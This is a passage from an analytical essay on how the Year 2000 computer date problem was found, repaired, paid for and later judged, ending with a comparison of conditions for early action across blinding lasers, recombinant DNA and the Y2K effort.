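*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, argues that once one viable mirror organism exists, the knowledge of how to make more could spread too fast to contain. It therefore rejects the usual approach of watching a technology develop and dealing with harm as it appears.

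Scientists still disagree about how early in the research to draw a line, because the same techniques also produce drugs and ordinary synthetic cells. The *Straits Times* article, by co-hosts of a September 2026 conference on the subject in Singapore, proposes closer scrutiny as research gets nearer to a self-replicating organism. This resembles the graded precautions of 1975, which biologists relaxed as evidence came in. They could gather that evidence by feeding altered bacteria to mice. Researchers can test how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, but they would have to make a whole mirror bacterium to find out how it behaves.

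## How was the Year 2000 computer problem repaired in time?

The Year 2000 problem was easier to study in advance than mirror life because anyone could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward. Programmers had known about the fault for decades, and correcting a single date was easy. The hard part was finding all the dates in old, half-forgotten programs before a fixed deadline.

### What two digits do to a calculation

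Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s had little storage, so they wrote 1966 as 66. This works as long as every year in a calculation begins with 19. To find the age of someone born in 1965, a program subtracts 65 from the last two digits of the current year. In 1999 this gives the correct age, 99 − 65 = 34, but in 2000 it gives 00 − 65 = −65 instead of 35.

A program that calculates a negative age might stop with an error, which is inconvenient but alerts somebody to the problem. If it ignores the minus sign, it will treat a 35-year-old as 65 and might start paying a pension. Sorting by date also goes wrong, because 00 comes before 99 and the newest record ends up with the oldest. Programs that handled future dates had these problems before 2000. In 1999, a payment card that expired in "00" could appear to be 99 years out of date.

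Leap years caused a separate error. Years divisible by four are leap years, except century years, which are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. So 2000 had a 29 February, though 1900 did not. Programs that used only the four-year rule happened to handle 2000 correctly, but those that included the century exception without the 400-year rule left out that day. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal agencies by the US audit office, therefore counted a system as compliant only if it also handled leap years.

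### Four digits, windows and replacements

The thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year, but this moved everything after the date in a record two places to the right. If an account number followed the date, a program that looked for it in the old place would read the wrong characters. Programmers therefore had to convert the old files and change every program that used them.

"Windowing" changed how programs read two-digit years without changing the stored data. A typical rule read 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049, and 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999. In 2000, a program using this rule would correctly calculate that someone born in 1965 was 35, but it would read a birth year of 1940 as 2040 and calculate an age of -40. A shop could use this window for its invoices, but a pension office could not use it for birth dates. No other window would fully solve the pension office's problem, because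 two digits can cover only 100 years and some pensioners live longer than that.

Two repaired systems could also read the same two-digit year differently. If one starts its window at 1950 and another at 1930, the first reads "40" as 2040 and the second as 1940. Programmers wrote "bridges", small programs that converted mismatched dates as they passed between systems.

Some owners replaced their systems or switched them off for good. Replacement was often the only choice for embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, because most were hard to reach and modify. Other owners, especially outside the United States, set their clocks back. Setting a clock back 28 years keeps the weekdays and leap years right, since 1972 has the same calendar as 2000. But every date the system prints is wrong, and someone still has to repair it later.

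### Why testing took half the effort

GAO expected testing to take agencies more than a year and over half of their Year 2000 budgets. Young (2000), in *Reflection on Y2K*, put testing at 50 to 80 per cent of the effort, based on his experience of managing such projects.

Changing a program can introduce new mistakes, and a program that works alone may fail when it exchanges dates with other programs. Twenty systems that all exchange data form 190 pairs, any of which could fail. IBM's method was to test one piece of software, then related pieces together, then the whole system, and finally the whole system with live data. Agencies often couldn't stop payments for testing, so they had to build a separate copy of the system and run it with the clock set forward.

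Young adds that firms tested nearly everything they had left unchanged, in case they had missed a date, and arranged further tests with every client. GAO estimated that formal testing finds 80 to 90 per cent of software errors, so if 1,000 remained after the repairs, staff would discover 100 to 200 of them only once the system was back in use. GAO wanted agencies to finish testing by the autumn of 1999 to leave time to fix these.

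### How a joke became a priority

In the autumn of 1977 Peter de Jager, a new computer operator at IBM, typed the year 77 into a banking system and wondered whether it distinguished between centuries. His manager laughed when he said the system would not work in 2000, according to Time's *The History And The Hype*. Bob Bemer, an older computer scientist, also gave warnings but met only derision and retired in 1982, Time reports.

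The manager's attitude made some financial sense. At 10 per cent interest, saving a dollar of repairs in 2000 was worth about 15 cents in 1980, and a company could expect to replace its software before then. But many didn't, and in 1997 many federal agencies were still using systems 20 to 25 years old, often poorly documented and written in obsolete languages.

In his September 1993 article "Doomsday 2000", de Jager likened the situation to the moments before a car crash. Many firms still put off the work. Young found that managers saw it as an expense that brought in no revenue, or assumed their newer systems were safe. He came across a system written in 1999 that still stored years as two digits.

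Pressure came from people who could make delay costly:

- Bank supervisors demanded that banks fix their systems. A handbook excerpted by the technology publisher InformIT cites an advisory letter from the Comptroller of the Currency, who oversees national banks.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told public companies that its anti-fraud rules covered what they disclosed about the problem. It also took action against brokers who failed to report their readiness.
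- Lawyers warned directors that they could be personally liable if they had not taken enough care. Young writes that some companies felt no urgency until then.
- Customers wrote the repair into contracts. In 1998 one client of Young's employer insisted on test dates in its renewal, with the right to leave if the firm missed them.
- Auditors at GAO put the problem on their list of high-risk government operations in February 1997.

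Insurers added to the pressure by excluding Year 2000 losses from some business policies. The SEC's rules worked slowly at first. Companies disclosed little in March 1998, and some left the subject out because they judged it immaterial to their business.

The effect of this pressure is hard to separate from that of the approaching date. But de Jager had made the technical argument years before most firms acted, so the argument alone was probably not enough to make them act.

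### The five phases

GAO's guide divided the work into five phases. One of its examples of a system at risk was the one that paid compensation and pensions to disabled veterans, which might have stopped or issued wildly wrong cheques. The department responsible would have gone through the phases roughly like this:

1. Awareness: the information chief explains the danger to the department's leaders, who appoint a manager and put their support in writing. Without that support, the technical staff might not get enough money or help from other offices.
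2. Assessment: staff list every system, its owner, its programming language and the outside systems that send it data. They also check whether they still have the source code, the text that programmers need to change a program. Then they rank the systems. Pension payments must work, while some minor office systems can wait.
3. Renovation: programmers convert, replace or retire each system, build the bridges and record every change.
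4. Validation: testers run the repaired system on a separate computer with dates after 1999.
5. Implementation: the department puts the repaired system into service, perhaps running the old one beside it for a while. It also keeps a contingency plan, such as processing cheques by hand.

The US government was behind schedule on its repairs. GAO wanted agencies to finish renovating their computer systems by mid-1998, but at the end of August 1997, 12 of the 24 largest agencies had not finished assessing them. Those 12 accounted for about 70 per cent of the expected federal cost of the repairs.

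In May 1997 only 21 per cent of the government's critical systems were ready, according to the White House Office of Management and Budget's *11th Quarterly Report* (1999). A year later about 40 per cent were ready, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998). At that pace the agencies would have finished in mid-2001. By 14 December 1999 they had 6,167 of 6,175 critical systems ready, or 99.9 per cent.

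Agencies reported these figures themselves, and an agency could have improved its score by classifying a difficult system as non-critical. This probably did not change the figures much by the end, since agencies also reported finishing over 97 per cent of the non-critical systems.

### A council with few powers

President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Year 2000 Computer Problem* records. He chose John Koskinen, a former senior official at the budget office, to lead it. Congress later provided $3.35 billion in emergency money for federal repairs.

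The Council had no general power to make private companies fix their computers. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that there was too little time for regulation from above, except in industries that the government already regulated heavily. In *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (Government Executive, 2020), Koskinen describes what he did instead.

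The Council identified 25 areas outside the federal government, including electricity and water treatment, where failures could cause serious trouble. In each area, it asked the national trade associations to organise the work with a federal agency. Many replied that they lobbied and wrote policy papers but never ran operations. Koskinen had to convince them that the government was there to help, not to give orders.

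He also used embarrassment, inviting every state to send its Year 2000 coordinator to a meeting and expecting any governor without a coordinator to appoint one quickly. He told governors, mayors and company presidents that they only needed to ask about progress at every senior meeting and didn't have to understand the problem.

From January 1999 the working groups published their progress every quarter. The oil and gas industry worried that admitting it was only 40 per cent finished would cause panic. Koskinen argued that people would be more likely to trust a later claim of success if the industry had first admitted it was behind.

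### The law that let companies talk

Companies could save one another work by sharing what they had found. If one bank learned that a model of cash machine failed in tests, the others would not have to discover it themselves. But finance and telephone companies told Koskinen that their lawyers had forbidden such exchanges. Competitors who shared information might break antitrust law, and a company that gave out a wrong answer in good faith might be sued.

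The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 19 October 1998 limited companies' liability for good-faith statements about the problem and eased some of the antitrust concerns. It did not excuse a company whose computers failed. Koskinen and his allies lacked time for the usual hearings and debate, so they needed unanimous consent in both houses, even though trial lawyers opposed limits on liability. When the House clerk asked for objections, nobody spoke. (Koskinen remembers this as the summer of 1998, which is a little early for a law dated October.)

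In July 1999 Congress passed a second law, the Y2K Act, to discourage frivolous lawsuits and encourage companies to settle problems out of court. The law could have weakened repair efforts, because companies were making repairs partly because they feared lawsuits. But it came late enough that it probably weakened few of them.

### Help across borders

A bank that had repaired its own computers could still lose foreign payments if its partners abroad had done nothing. In December 1998 the United Nations hosted a meeting of national coordinators, which Koskinen had hoped about 30 countries would attend. He recalls that 100 came, though the Senate committee counted about 120. He told Congress that probably half the delegates weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries attended the next meeting, in June 1999.

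According to its final report, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) opened in February 1999 under UN auspices with World Bank money. It sent a bulletin to more than 400 correspondents about every ten days, but it could not order governments to do anything. The Center attributes countries' cooperation to the threat they all faced and their dependence on one another.

Britain also relied heavily on persuasion. In 1997 its government set up Action 2000 to warn and advise businesses. Prospect's *The year 2000 bomb* reports that a consultancy tested 4,000 popular software packages and found that 64.2 per cent could produce "non-compliant results". These included programs that made only occasional mistakes as well as those that stopped working in 2000, and a consultancy had an incentive to report a high figure. In 1998, audits of 100,000 British personal computers found that a quarter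 could not handle the change of date.

### What it cost

The best-documented spending figure covers only the US government. The Office of Management and Budget put federal spending at $8.38 billion for the fiscal years 1996 to 2000. This includes finding and fixing problems, testing, planning for failures, and repairing equipment such as heating systems. It excludes upgrades agencies would have made anyway and the federal share of the cost of repairing state systems.

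*The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a Commerce Department study, estimated the national cost at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident. Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999) reports that this total covers 1995 to 2001, so it includes repairs expected after the date change. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* gives $114 billion from the same study, but $365 per resident fits the lower total, since the country had about 273 million people.

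| Who made the estimate | Amount | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | $8.38 billion | US federal agencies |
| Brown and Campbell | About $100 billion | US government and business |
| International Data Corporation, a research firm | $134 billion | United States |
| Gartner Group, a consultancy | $150–225 billion | United States |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | $200 billion | Private organisations worldwide |
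| Gartner Group, as quoted by Young | $300 billion | Worldwide |
| International Data Corporation | $320 billion | Worldwide |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | $500 billion | Worldwide |

The worldwide totals are much less certain. If Gartner's two figures are both right, the United States paid for half to three-quarters of the world's repairs, although the Senate Special Committee estimated that the country had only a quarter of the world's computers. American systems were more complex and more connected, so a large share is plausible. But nobody agreed on how to count the costs, and Young found that many companies could not track their own in detail.

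Early budgets often estimated the cost of repairs by multiplying the number of lines of code by a price per line. In 1996 the price was $1 to $2, and people expected it to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reports that it fell instead to a few cents, because automatic tools became good at finding and correcting dates. The cost of repairing a program of 300,000 lines therefore fell from at least $300,000 to perhaps $9,000.

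Young remembers the opposite, with contractors raising their prices as the deadline approached and tools doing less than promised. Both accounts could be true. A tool can correct code cheaply, but somebody still has to find the program, test it and check it with every client, and there were too few people to do that work.

### The dates that windowing postponed

Windowing gave each program that used it a new deadline. A program that reads 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049 will read 2050 as 1950. The Conversation points out that most of these programs should be gone by then, but critical systems can last a very long time.

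Programs with shorter windows have already run out of years. On 1 January 2020, unpatched copies of Splunk, software that companies use to search computer logs, stopped recognising the current year when it was written with two digits, because they accepted two-digit years only up to 19. Splunk did not exist in 2000, so the fault came from newer code that still handled two-digit years, not from a Year 2000 repair. New York's parking meters stopped taking cards the same day, but that was because nobody had extended an expiry date in the payment software.

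The next widespread limit comes from a different way of storing time. Many Unix systems, a family that includes Linux, count the seconds since the start of 1 January 1970. Older ones store the count in 32 binary digits, one of them for the sign, so the count cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. It will reach that limit at 03:14:07 Universal Time on 19 January 2038. One second later, the count typically flips to its most negative value, which the computer reads as a date in December 1901.

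The repair is to use 64 digits, which is enough to count seconds for about 292 billion years. By 2026 this repair was well advanced in mainstream software. Linux had supported it on 32-bit machines since 2020, and Debian, a widely used version of Linux, adopted it for almost all its remaining 32-bit editions in August 2025. Old routers, meters and factory controllers are harder to fix because many never receive updates. Programs that store dates in their own files may need separate repairs.

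The Senate committee expected 2038 to cause less trouble than 2000 because the limit is specific to particular software rather than the result of a habit shared by programmers everywhere. The Conversation expects owners to have replaced most of the affected systems long before then. That is reasonable, though managers in the 1970s could have said the same about their systems. As with the payment cards of 1999, some programs will have to handle dates past the limit before 2038 arrives. For example, a lender's software will need to record that a 15-year loan made in 2026 ends in 2041.

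### Timing, cost and aim

The repair meets the three tests for preemptive governance, though less clearly than its fixed deadline suggests. Most of the work came before 2000, but not before the first failures. Brown and Campbell cite surveys in which a majority of firms had already had failures by late 1999. Firms generally corrected these quickly and without serious disruption, so the harm was not yet large-scale. This does not show whether it would have become large-scale without the repairs.

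The work was costly, even on the lowest estimate. Much of it was voluntary, but banks had to answer to their supervisors and federal agencies to the White House. Unlike the shipowners of 1912, the companies that paid for repairs were also protecting themselves, because a firm that could not send out bills would suffer along with its customers.

Most of the work was meant to fix the date fault, but the totals probably include spending that had other purposes. The US Postal Service, for instance, completely renovated its information systems. Brown and Campbell suspected that some companies were only buying sooner what they would have bought anyway, so the $100 billion may overstate the extra cost of the repair.

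## Did the Year 2000 repairs prevent a disaster?

The repairs prevented many failures, but it is harder to show that they prevented a disaster. Countries and firms that seemed to have done little also had few serious problems, which surprised close observers. In September 1999 the US Senate's special committee warned that breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing nations could raise American energy prices and even cause a mild downturn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. That November Taskforce 2000, a British awareness body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and other countries for five weeks around the new year.

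None of these countries suffered major disruption. Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in an international readiness group, said "we expected there to be some significant blowouts". Her remark appears in *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a news report on the Cult Education Institute's website.

### How little did the unprepared do?

Italy is the best documented case. Its official committee on the problem first met in February 1999, and the committee's head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. The Australian economist Quiggin, who had doubted the danger at the time, writes in his critique *The Y2K scare* (2005) that Italians repaired only critical systems.

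But Italy still spent about $2.5 billion in 1999. That was $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela. The number of telephone lines is a rough measure of how computerised a country was. These figures appear in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture at Gresham College in London by an engineer who had led international work on the problem at the consultancy Deloitte.

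The comparison overstates Italy's relative spending, because Americans had started earlier. International Data Corporation (IDC), which supplied the data, put total American spending at $134 billion, or about $780 a line. If Italy had spent nothing before 1999, it would have spent about an eighth as much per line as the United States. The true proportion was probably between an eighth and a half.

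There is less evidence on the other two countries, Russia and South Korea. Most analysts agreed that Russia spent less per person than the United States, but accounts of its inaction rarely include a figure. The Conversation names South Korea as another country that did little, also without figures. South Korea did have a national coordinator, who is presumably the participant listed for "Korea" in *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (2000), a record of an international call on 4 January from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Having a coordinator doesn't show how many systems the country repaired, but it is a reason not to treat South Korea as a clear example of inaction.

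In its final report, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem suggested that it had underestimated how much work other countries did in the last two months of 1999. It also thought that multinational companies had pushed their host countries to prepare, and that emergency plans had worked better than expected. Some operators switched to manual control or kept extra staff on duty over the new year. These explanations are plausible, but the committee offered them after its forecast had failed, with few measurements to support them. It conceded that little was known about how much other countries had automated their power and telephone networks.

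Some failures also went unreported. Australia, Britain, Germany and 29 other countries reported no incidents on the official international website, though reliable news services had found many in those countries. Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said that people abroad had kept quiet out of embarrassment, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. People could have hidden many wrong invoices this way, but hardly a national blackout.

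### The case for waiting

Quiggin thinks most of the money was wasted. He would still have repaired the few critical systems that had to run without interruption, such as aircraft navigation. For the rest, he favoured "fix on failure", the usual way of handling software faults, in which the owner corrects faults only after they appear.

He argued that organisations already knew how to cope with unreliable computers. Where a failure would be dangerous, engineers added backups or made the equipment fail safely. The gate at a level crossing, for example, drops shut if it loses power. He also argued that chips inside machinery were unlikely to depend on the correct date, because otherwise changing a battery would reset the date and stop the machine.

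Quiggin also thought that the events of 1999 had settled the question. Financial programs use future dates, and many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999, so faults should have appeared gradually. Gartner expected 35 per cent of failures to occur in 1999. No critical system failures were reported that year, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

This inference is weaker than it looks. Suppose three critical failures were coming, each with an independent 35 per cent chance of occurring in 1999. The chance of seeing none that year would be 0.65³, or 27 per cent. The chance would fall to 5 per cent only if seven failures were coming. Systems that control machinery also tend to use the current date, so they were less likely to fail early than programs that calculate loan repayments, which use future dates.

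Timing also limits how much Quiggin's advice could have saved. He says that evidence available early in 1999 justified waiting, but most of the money had already been spent by then. By IDC's figures, American spending in 1999 was $34 billion, about a quarter of the total.

Quiggin is more convincing about why organisations overspent. Managers who argued for waiting would get little credit for saving money and a lot of blame if a system failed. Those who wanted every system checked would be safe whether or not the checks were needed, because people would take a quiet new year as proof of success. Fear of lawsuits strengthened this bias. Quiggin thinks American juries are especially hard on companies that knowingly ignore a small risk.

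Boards that feared being sued might well have approved unnecessary work, which weakens a common defence of the spending. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports that Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on the problem, argued that the boards of listed companies would never have let their companies squander hundreds of millions of dollars.

Quiggin goes too far when he uses lawsuits to help explain why only English-speaking countries made a large, systematic effort. The Senate committee noted that some analysts believed Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States. Neither country has the same tradition of lawsuits.

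### Did the unprepared benefit from other people's work?

One reply to Quiggin is that people who did nothing still received repaired software. Rankin (2000) points out in *Y2K*, a New Zealand newspaper-style column from the first week of January, that American firms dominated the design of hardware and software, so a problem fixed in the United States was often fixed everywhere.

The failures at businesses that missed these corrections were annoying rather than disastrous, but they show that the corrections mattered. Some merchants had not installed a free upgrade to a payment program called CyberCash, and their customers' cards were charged twice. A small trucking firm in Portland skipped an upgrade to its accounting program and could not open its accounts.

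Quiggin answers that if corrections spread so easily, Australia should have waited for them as Italy did. Waiting might have been sensible for Australia alone, but if every country had waited, nobody would have developed the corrections or the cheap repair tools. A supplier's upgrade can't repair a program that a bank wrote for itself, so shared corrections better explain why small firms avoided trouble than why Italian banks did.

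Another reply is that less computerised countries had less to lose. Before the new year, the International Y2K Cooperation Center had already predicted only moderate effects, partly because most infrastructure made limited use of digital controls, E-Commerce Times reported.

The argument works for poor countries, though some of them did have problems. The Gambia reported power cuts and failures in its transport, customs, tax and treasury systems. The argument works less well for Italy, where computers were widely used. Quiggin adds that old mainframe programs were supposed to be the most vulnerable, so countries that still relied on them should have suffered most.

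### What tests found before 2000

Tests are better evidence than comparisons between countries, because they show what a particular system did when its date changed. In 1997 the car maker Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks that the company needed to pay its workers failed. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility ran the same test, and the computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Britain's defence ministry found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier missiles from firing at enemy aircraft.

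Thomas takes these cases from news reports and websites of mixed quality, and he had sold such testing for a living. Still, the cases are specific enough to show that the fault was real.

An industrial accident also counts against Quiggin's claim that well-designed systems would not depend on dates. On 31 December 1996, the last day of a leap year, the control system at an aluminium plant subtracted 366 from 366. It could not handle the resulting zero and shut down the whole plant, which damaged equipment and caused a long production delay. The plant's owners warned a sister plant running the same software, where staff overrode the system in time.

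Other tests supported Quiggin by showing that such faults were rare in machinery. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and about 4 per cent of those, or roughly three, had a fault. Each faulty controller could have forced Kraft to stop a production line, but the rest needed no repair.

Forecasts changed even more. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips to fail. After tests in the last quarter of 1999, they expected only 0.001 per cent to fail. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. The old rate implied at least 800 failures there, and the new one less than half a failure. Much of the work on embedded chips was therefore unnecessary, but people learned this only by testing.

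None of these tests measured how long a failure would have lasted. Chrysler's staff might have opened the doors within an hour by setting a clock back, but repairing a payroll program after it had corrupted thousands of records would have taken much longer.

### What failed in 2000

The Senate committee collected hundreds of reports of failures after the new year and concluded that none had caused serious disruption. It had not verified each report or confirmed that a date fault caused the failure. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, paid $50 million one day late. A boiler pump failure left 8,900 people in Russia's far east without heat. A South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900.

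Small firms seem to have had many failures and coped with them. According to the committee's list, more than 15 per cent of small businesses in France had faults in their finance, personnel or production systems, and about 5 per cent of private firms in Britain had computer failures. This is good evidence for fixing such systems after they fail rather than before.

Some accounts exaggerate the damage. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, citing a web page that no longer exists. The committee describes minor faults at seven American plants, none in safety systems, and mostly minor trouble abroad. The worst case it gives was at a Ukrainian plant, where power generation fell by 45 per cent.

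The most serious documented harm came from PathLAN, a program that nine British hospitals used. In January 2000 it began to calculate pregnant women's ages incorrectly, and so it also miscalculated their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, which depends partly on age. More than 150 women received wrong results, and staff told women who should have been in the high-risk group that they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with Down's syndrome.

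Repairing the program only after it failed would not have protected these women, because nobody knew it had failed. It had worked for a decade and kept producing believable results. Because screening happens months before birth, the fault must have gone unnoticed for months. Early repair could have prevented the harm, but the repair effort missed the fault.

According to Thomas, a botched Year 2000 repair caused the best-known military failure. At midnight Greenwich time, the Pentagon lost all ability to process data from some of its reconnaissance satellites for two and a half hours. For several days afterwards, it received only a trickle of data from five satellites. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* describes a satellite being knocked out, but the fault was in the system on the ground.

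Other repairs went wrong too. An Australian utility could not issue accurate bills or collect direct debits after a replacement system went badly, and it ran out of money and needed a state rescue. The drawbacks of acting early include these failures as well as the money spent on programmers.

### When does early repair pay?

A simple calculation can separate the parts of this argument. Let *C* be the cost of early repair, *p* the probability that unrepaired systems cause a disaster, and *L* the loss if they do. Let *r* be the share of that loss that only early repair can prevent, because people could not fix the systems quickly enough afterwards.

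If the disaster was coming, early repair saves *rL*. Its average benefit is therefore *p* × *rL*, and it pays when this is greater than *C*. Dividing both sides by *rL* gives the break-even condition:

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

Suppose early repair costs $100 billion, the possible loss is $1,000 billion, and 80 per cent of that loss can be avoided only by acting in advance. The threshold is then 100 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 12.5 per cent. The repair cost is close to an actual estimate for the United States, but the other figures are illustrative.

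Quiggin's claim amounts to saying that *r* was small, since most owners could have fixed their systems after they failed. The threshold then rises quickly:

| Share of loss avoidable only by acting early | Probability of disaster needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |

Below 10 per cent, early repair would lose money even if the disaster were certain.

A programme can also pass this test as a whole while wasting most of its budget. Suppose repairs to critical systems cost $30 billion and guard against $800 billion of the possible loss, 95 per cent of which is avoidable only in advance. Repairs to everything else cost $70 billion and guard against the remaining $200 billion, of which 20 per cent is avoidable only in advance. The totals and the 12.5 per cent threshold are the same as before. But the critical repairs would be worth their cost at a probability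 of about 4 per cent, while the others would never be, because they would cost $70 billion to save at most $40 billion.

Defenders of the repairs often compare them to fire insurance. Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, wrote in 2000 that people should not regret paying their premiums just because their house hasn't burned down. He's right that a good outcome doesn't prove the spending was foolish, but the comparison doesn't show that the amount spent was reasonable. Guenier conceded that companies had perhaps spent too much. He also explained that Italy's big companies had not ignored the problem, which is hard to reconcile with Taskforce 2000's advice to stay away from the country.

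Barton reports, in *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers*, IDC's later estimate that hype had wasted $70 billion, about 22 per cent of what IDC estimated as the total worldwide cost. The chairman of New Zealand's readiness commission objected that IDC had drawn its conclusion from countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which relied less on technology. The $70 billion is therefore a rough guess, but it is far too small a share of the cost to suggest that the whole effort was useless.

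The evidence best supports early repair of large systems that handled payments, pensions and bills, because a fault could corrupt records faster than staff could correct them by hand. It also supports early repair of medical and other programs whose errors could go unnoticed. For machinery, it supports testing more strongly than wholesale replacement.

The case for the repairs is much weaker for small firms, schools and office equipment. Quiggin sat on the board of a government body that had no date-critical systems, yet the recommended checks included its microwave ovens. Thomas, who defends the repairs, says some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had no clock, and forced customers to replace it.

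The repairs probably prevented serious and expensive disruption, at least in the most computerised countries. Nobody has shown that they prevented the collapse of society, and governments did not try very hard to find out. Australia's official report on a national effort costing an estimated A$12 billion was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

### How it came to be remembered as a hoax

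Within a week of 1 January 2000, Rankin was answering claims that computer consultants had invented the whole problem. The Irish Times asked whether the problem had been the biggest con of all time, and cited the countries that had spent little on it.

The public had expected something dramatic. In a poll by *Time* and CNN about a year earlier, 59 per cent of respondents had said they were somewhat or very concerned about the Year 2000 problem. News stories had described planes falling from the sky and power stations failing at midnight. When none of that happened, many people concluded that there had never been a problem. This is an example of the preparedness paradox, and the deadline made it worse by encouraging everyone to judge the result in a single night.

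Zachary Loeb, a historian writing in Newsday twenty years later, traces the belief that the problem was a hoax to two mistakes. People took the lack of disasters abroad as proof that the danger was invented, and they thought nothing had gone wrong. Programmers had corrected many of the faults within hours, before most people heard of them.

The belief also had some basis in fact, since consultants and suppliers had profited from exaggeration. But Quiggin, the best-known academic critic of the repairs, thinks the consultants and suppliers only amplified and took advantage of a worry that already existed.

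According to The Conversation, climate change deniers and opponents of vaccination now cite the episode as evidence that experts can't be trusted. In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years after the event, Quiggin writes that governments spent heavily on the Year 2000 problem with almost no peer-reviewed research to guide them, whereas decades of research on climate change have failed to move them to vigorous action.

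## What conditions made early action possible?

Diplomats banned blinding lasers, biologists postponed their own experiments, and companies repaired their own computers. Eight conditions might explain why these people acted early, and none of the three cases met all eight. (Whether the action then prevented any harm is a separate matter.)

| Condition | Blinding lasers | Recombinant DNA | Year 2000 problem |
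|---|---|---|---|
| People could demonstrate the danger | Yes, from eye injuries | No | Yes, by setting a clock forward |
| A deadline or a sign that the danger was near | Weapons on sale or close to production | Experiments ready to start | Fixed date |
| Few people had to agree | Partly: few countries had such weapons, but one state could block the protocol | Yes | No |
| Acting cost little | Yes | Partly: delays from seven months to over two years | No: about $100 billion in the United States |
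| A narrow target | Yes | Yes | Yes, but hidden in old programs |
| A trusted body did the technical work | The Red Cross | A National Academy of Sciences group, then the NIH | No single body |
| Private incentives | Hardly any | Fear of lawsuits and outside regulation | Strong |
| Somebody could enforce the measure | No | Only from 1976, through funding | Partly: over banks and federal agencies |

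### What one case can rule out

A single success without a condition is enough to show that early action doesn't require it. Most of the eight fail this test.

The biologists acted although nobody could demonstrate the danger. Grace points out that they could still describe the organism that worried them and the experiment that would create it, and that they already had the equipment. Having such a specific scenario may have partly made up for the lack of evidence.

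Only the Year 2000 problem had a fixed date, and even then most firms waited until the late 1990s. For blinding lasers and recombinant DNA, there was a visible sign that the danger was close. Lasers had no such sign in the 1970s, when diplomats discussed them as one of several "future weapons". According to *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020), in which two German political scientists compare weapons campaigns, lasers seemed less urgent than napalm, which had already done terrible damage.

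Early action may not require even a warning sign, since the US government has banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms, which nobody can make yet. But the ban may not last once somebody can make them.

Enforcement isn't necessary either, since neither the laser ban nor the 1974 moratorium had any. Grace found that the research paused mainly because of informal pressure among scientists. Drug companies also followed the NIH guidelines, though they weren't required to. They were more rigorous about it than most universities, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety.

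Private incentives played little part in the laser ban, but they mattered at Asilomar. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, asked Paul Berg for a chance to speak at the conference. On the last night he described what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research harmed someone. His talk frightened the audience, and participants widely believed it encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day.

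The Year 2000 repairs involved too many owners for all of them to agree, but they didn't need to, because a firm that repaired its billing system benefited even if its competitors did nothing. A firm that skipped the work mostly hurt itself and its customers. By contrast, one laboratory that ignored the moratorium might have released an organism that endangered everyone, and one army with blinding lasers would have given its rivals a reason to want them. A small number of participants therefore helps most where a single holdout can make the effort fail. Grace reports that the astronomer Martin Rees credits the small size of the field in 1975 with making a voluntary consensus easier.

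Early action can be expensive, as the Year 2000 repairs were, but the companies that paid for them were protecting their own business. Whether people act early seems to depend on how what they must give up compares with what they expect to gain or avoid. Armies gave up a laser that few generals wanted. Most biologists accepted a delay and some extra rules, which reduced their risk of lawsuits and of harsher rules written by outsiders. The shipowners of 1912 had no such reason to pay for lifeboats.

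A narrow target remains a candidate, because all three cases had one. The diplomats banned one kind of laser, the biologists first deferred two types of experiment, and the programmers looked for one kind of error. The technical work is a less certain candidate. Somebody did it in every case, but for the Year 2000 problem, auditors, suppliers, trade associations and consultants shared it, and not everyone trusted the consultants.

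### A list drawn from weapons bans

Weapons bans offer more cases, including many failures. Two American law professors studied them separately in 2015. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, compared failed attempts to ban crossbows, aerial bombing, submarines and nuclear weapons with more successful bans, such as those on chemical weapons and blinding lasers. She identified eight traits that successful bans tend to share. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, examined a similar range of weapons and identified six traits that affect whether governments will accept limits on one. Crootof later combined the two studies into a list of twelve conditions. (She credits Watts with seven factors, but his article names six.)

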